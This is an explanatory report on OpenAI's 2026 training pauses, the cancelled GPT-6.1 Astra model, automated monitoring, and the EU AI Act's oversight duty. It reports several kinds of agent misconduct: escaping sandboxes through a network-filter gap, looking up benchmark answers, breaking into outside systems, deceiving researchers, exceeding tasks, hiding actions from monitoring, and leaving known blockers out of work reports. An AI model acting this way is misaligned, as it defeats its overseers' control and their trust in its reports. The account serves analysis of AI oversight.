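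OpenAI paused some work on its models twice in 2026 despite competition. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

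The second pause began after an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's questions in the stored copy and searched them for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filter. OpenAI abandoned that model, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

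OpenAI then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model. In effect, this turned the models back into tools within the company, since they could still answer questions but could not take actions.

OpenAI's pause in training frontier models lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The pause only delayed training, but a new restriction outlasted it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's decision to train frontier models "with no internet access" until it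 has adequate safeguards.

The restriction reduces what a model in training can affect, but not its autonomy, because nobody approves the model's individual actions inside the sealed environment. It is a serious attempt to close one route, in which systems exceed the scope they were given, but it may not close it completely. OpenAI had already cut back its connections after July, and agents it assigned to look for escape routes still found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

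Neither pause brought back human approval of each action, and the lasting safeguards are mostly automatic. Programs monitor the models for signs of unauthorised access, theft or sabotage and alert staff in serious cases. The staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watched. In the insurance example, by contrast, human review made each claim take 11 times as long. Cheap monitoring reduces the temptation to run agents with no oversight, but it also makes human review look even more expensive.

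### A model withheld, and its replacement

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human assistance. In tests, it reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

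The cancellation does not clearly refute the claim that competition always favours the more autonomous system, even though OpenAI gave up a product with exactly the improvement the demand argument says customers want. It also fits the demand argument, because an agent that ignores its instructions may be worth less to customers than one that needs more help, and Gwern's prediction allows for agents that are considerably worse. A stricter test would be a model that customers wanted and that paid for itself despite harming other people.

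OpenAI cancelled a model that it said fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than they would have for an October release.

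The replacement did not clearly solve the second problem. In OpenAI's tests, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Such omissions would make it harder for a user who supervises by reading reports to know when to step in. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since the quoted comparisons are with the older GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons give little reason to think that OpenAI waited until its models were easier to supervise than before.

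One feature of the new model does reduce the delay from involving people. According to Search Engine Journal, developers can let the model ask the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose a task takes the agent 20 minutes, and the user takes ten minutes to answer a question halfway through. If the agent has to stop, the task takes 30 minutes. If it has ten minutes of other work to do, it still finishes in 20, so a developer would save no time by telling it not to ask. This weakens the incentive to remove people, but only where the work can go on without the answer.

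### What the limits cost

OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", and a significant number of its projects were still on hold in August.

Restrictions on AI systems have also deprived customers of useful abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Security staff need that ability as much as criminals do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI deliberately widened the deployment overhang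 in this field by tightening its limits on the new model. It concedes that these limits obstruct some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

While OpenAI's agents were trying to break out of its test environments, the company found a fault in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times reports that an attacker could have used the fault to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but released a new version only after OpenAI contacted them. Agents with less freedom to search might have missed the fault, and criminals might have found it first. The value of the limits on customers depends on whether they prevent more attacks than repairs, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to judge that.

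### A legal duty that has yet to begin

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Employers and other organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

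The duty doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that rejects applicants while a trained manager watches and can intervene might comply, although it would be above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the duty rarely applies in the field where agents are most common.

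Within its scope, the Act could reduce the incentive to remove people, because breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If removing oversight saved an employer €200,000 a year, a yearly chance of just over 1.3 per cent of receiving a €15 million fine would cancel the saving. On paper, the Act also addresses delegation, since a manager who approves every rejection unread is not guarding against excessive trust in the system. Enforcing this would require evidence of how the manager works.

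The duty was due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it. As The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated rejections of job applicants, but until December 2027 an employer can't be fined under the AI Act for leaving its hiring software without trained oversight.
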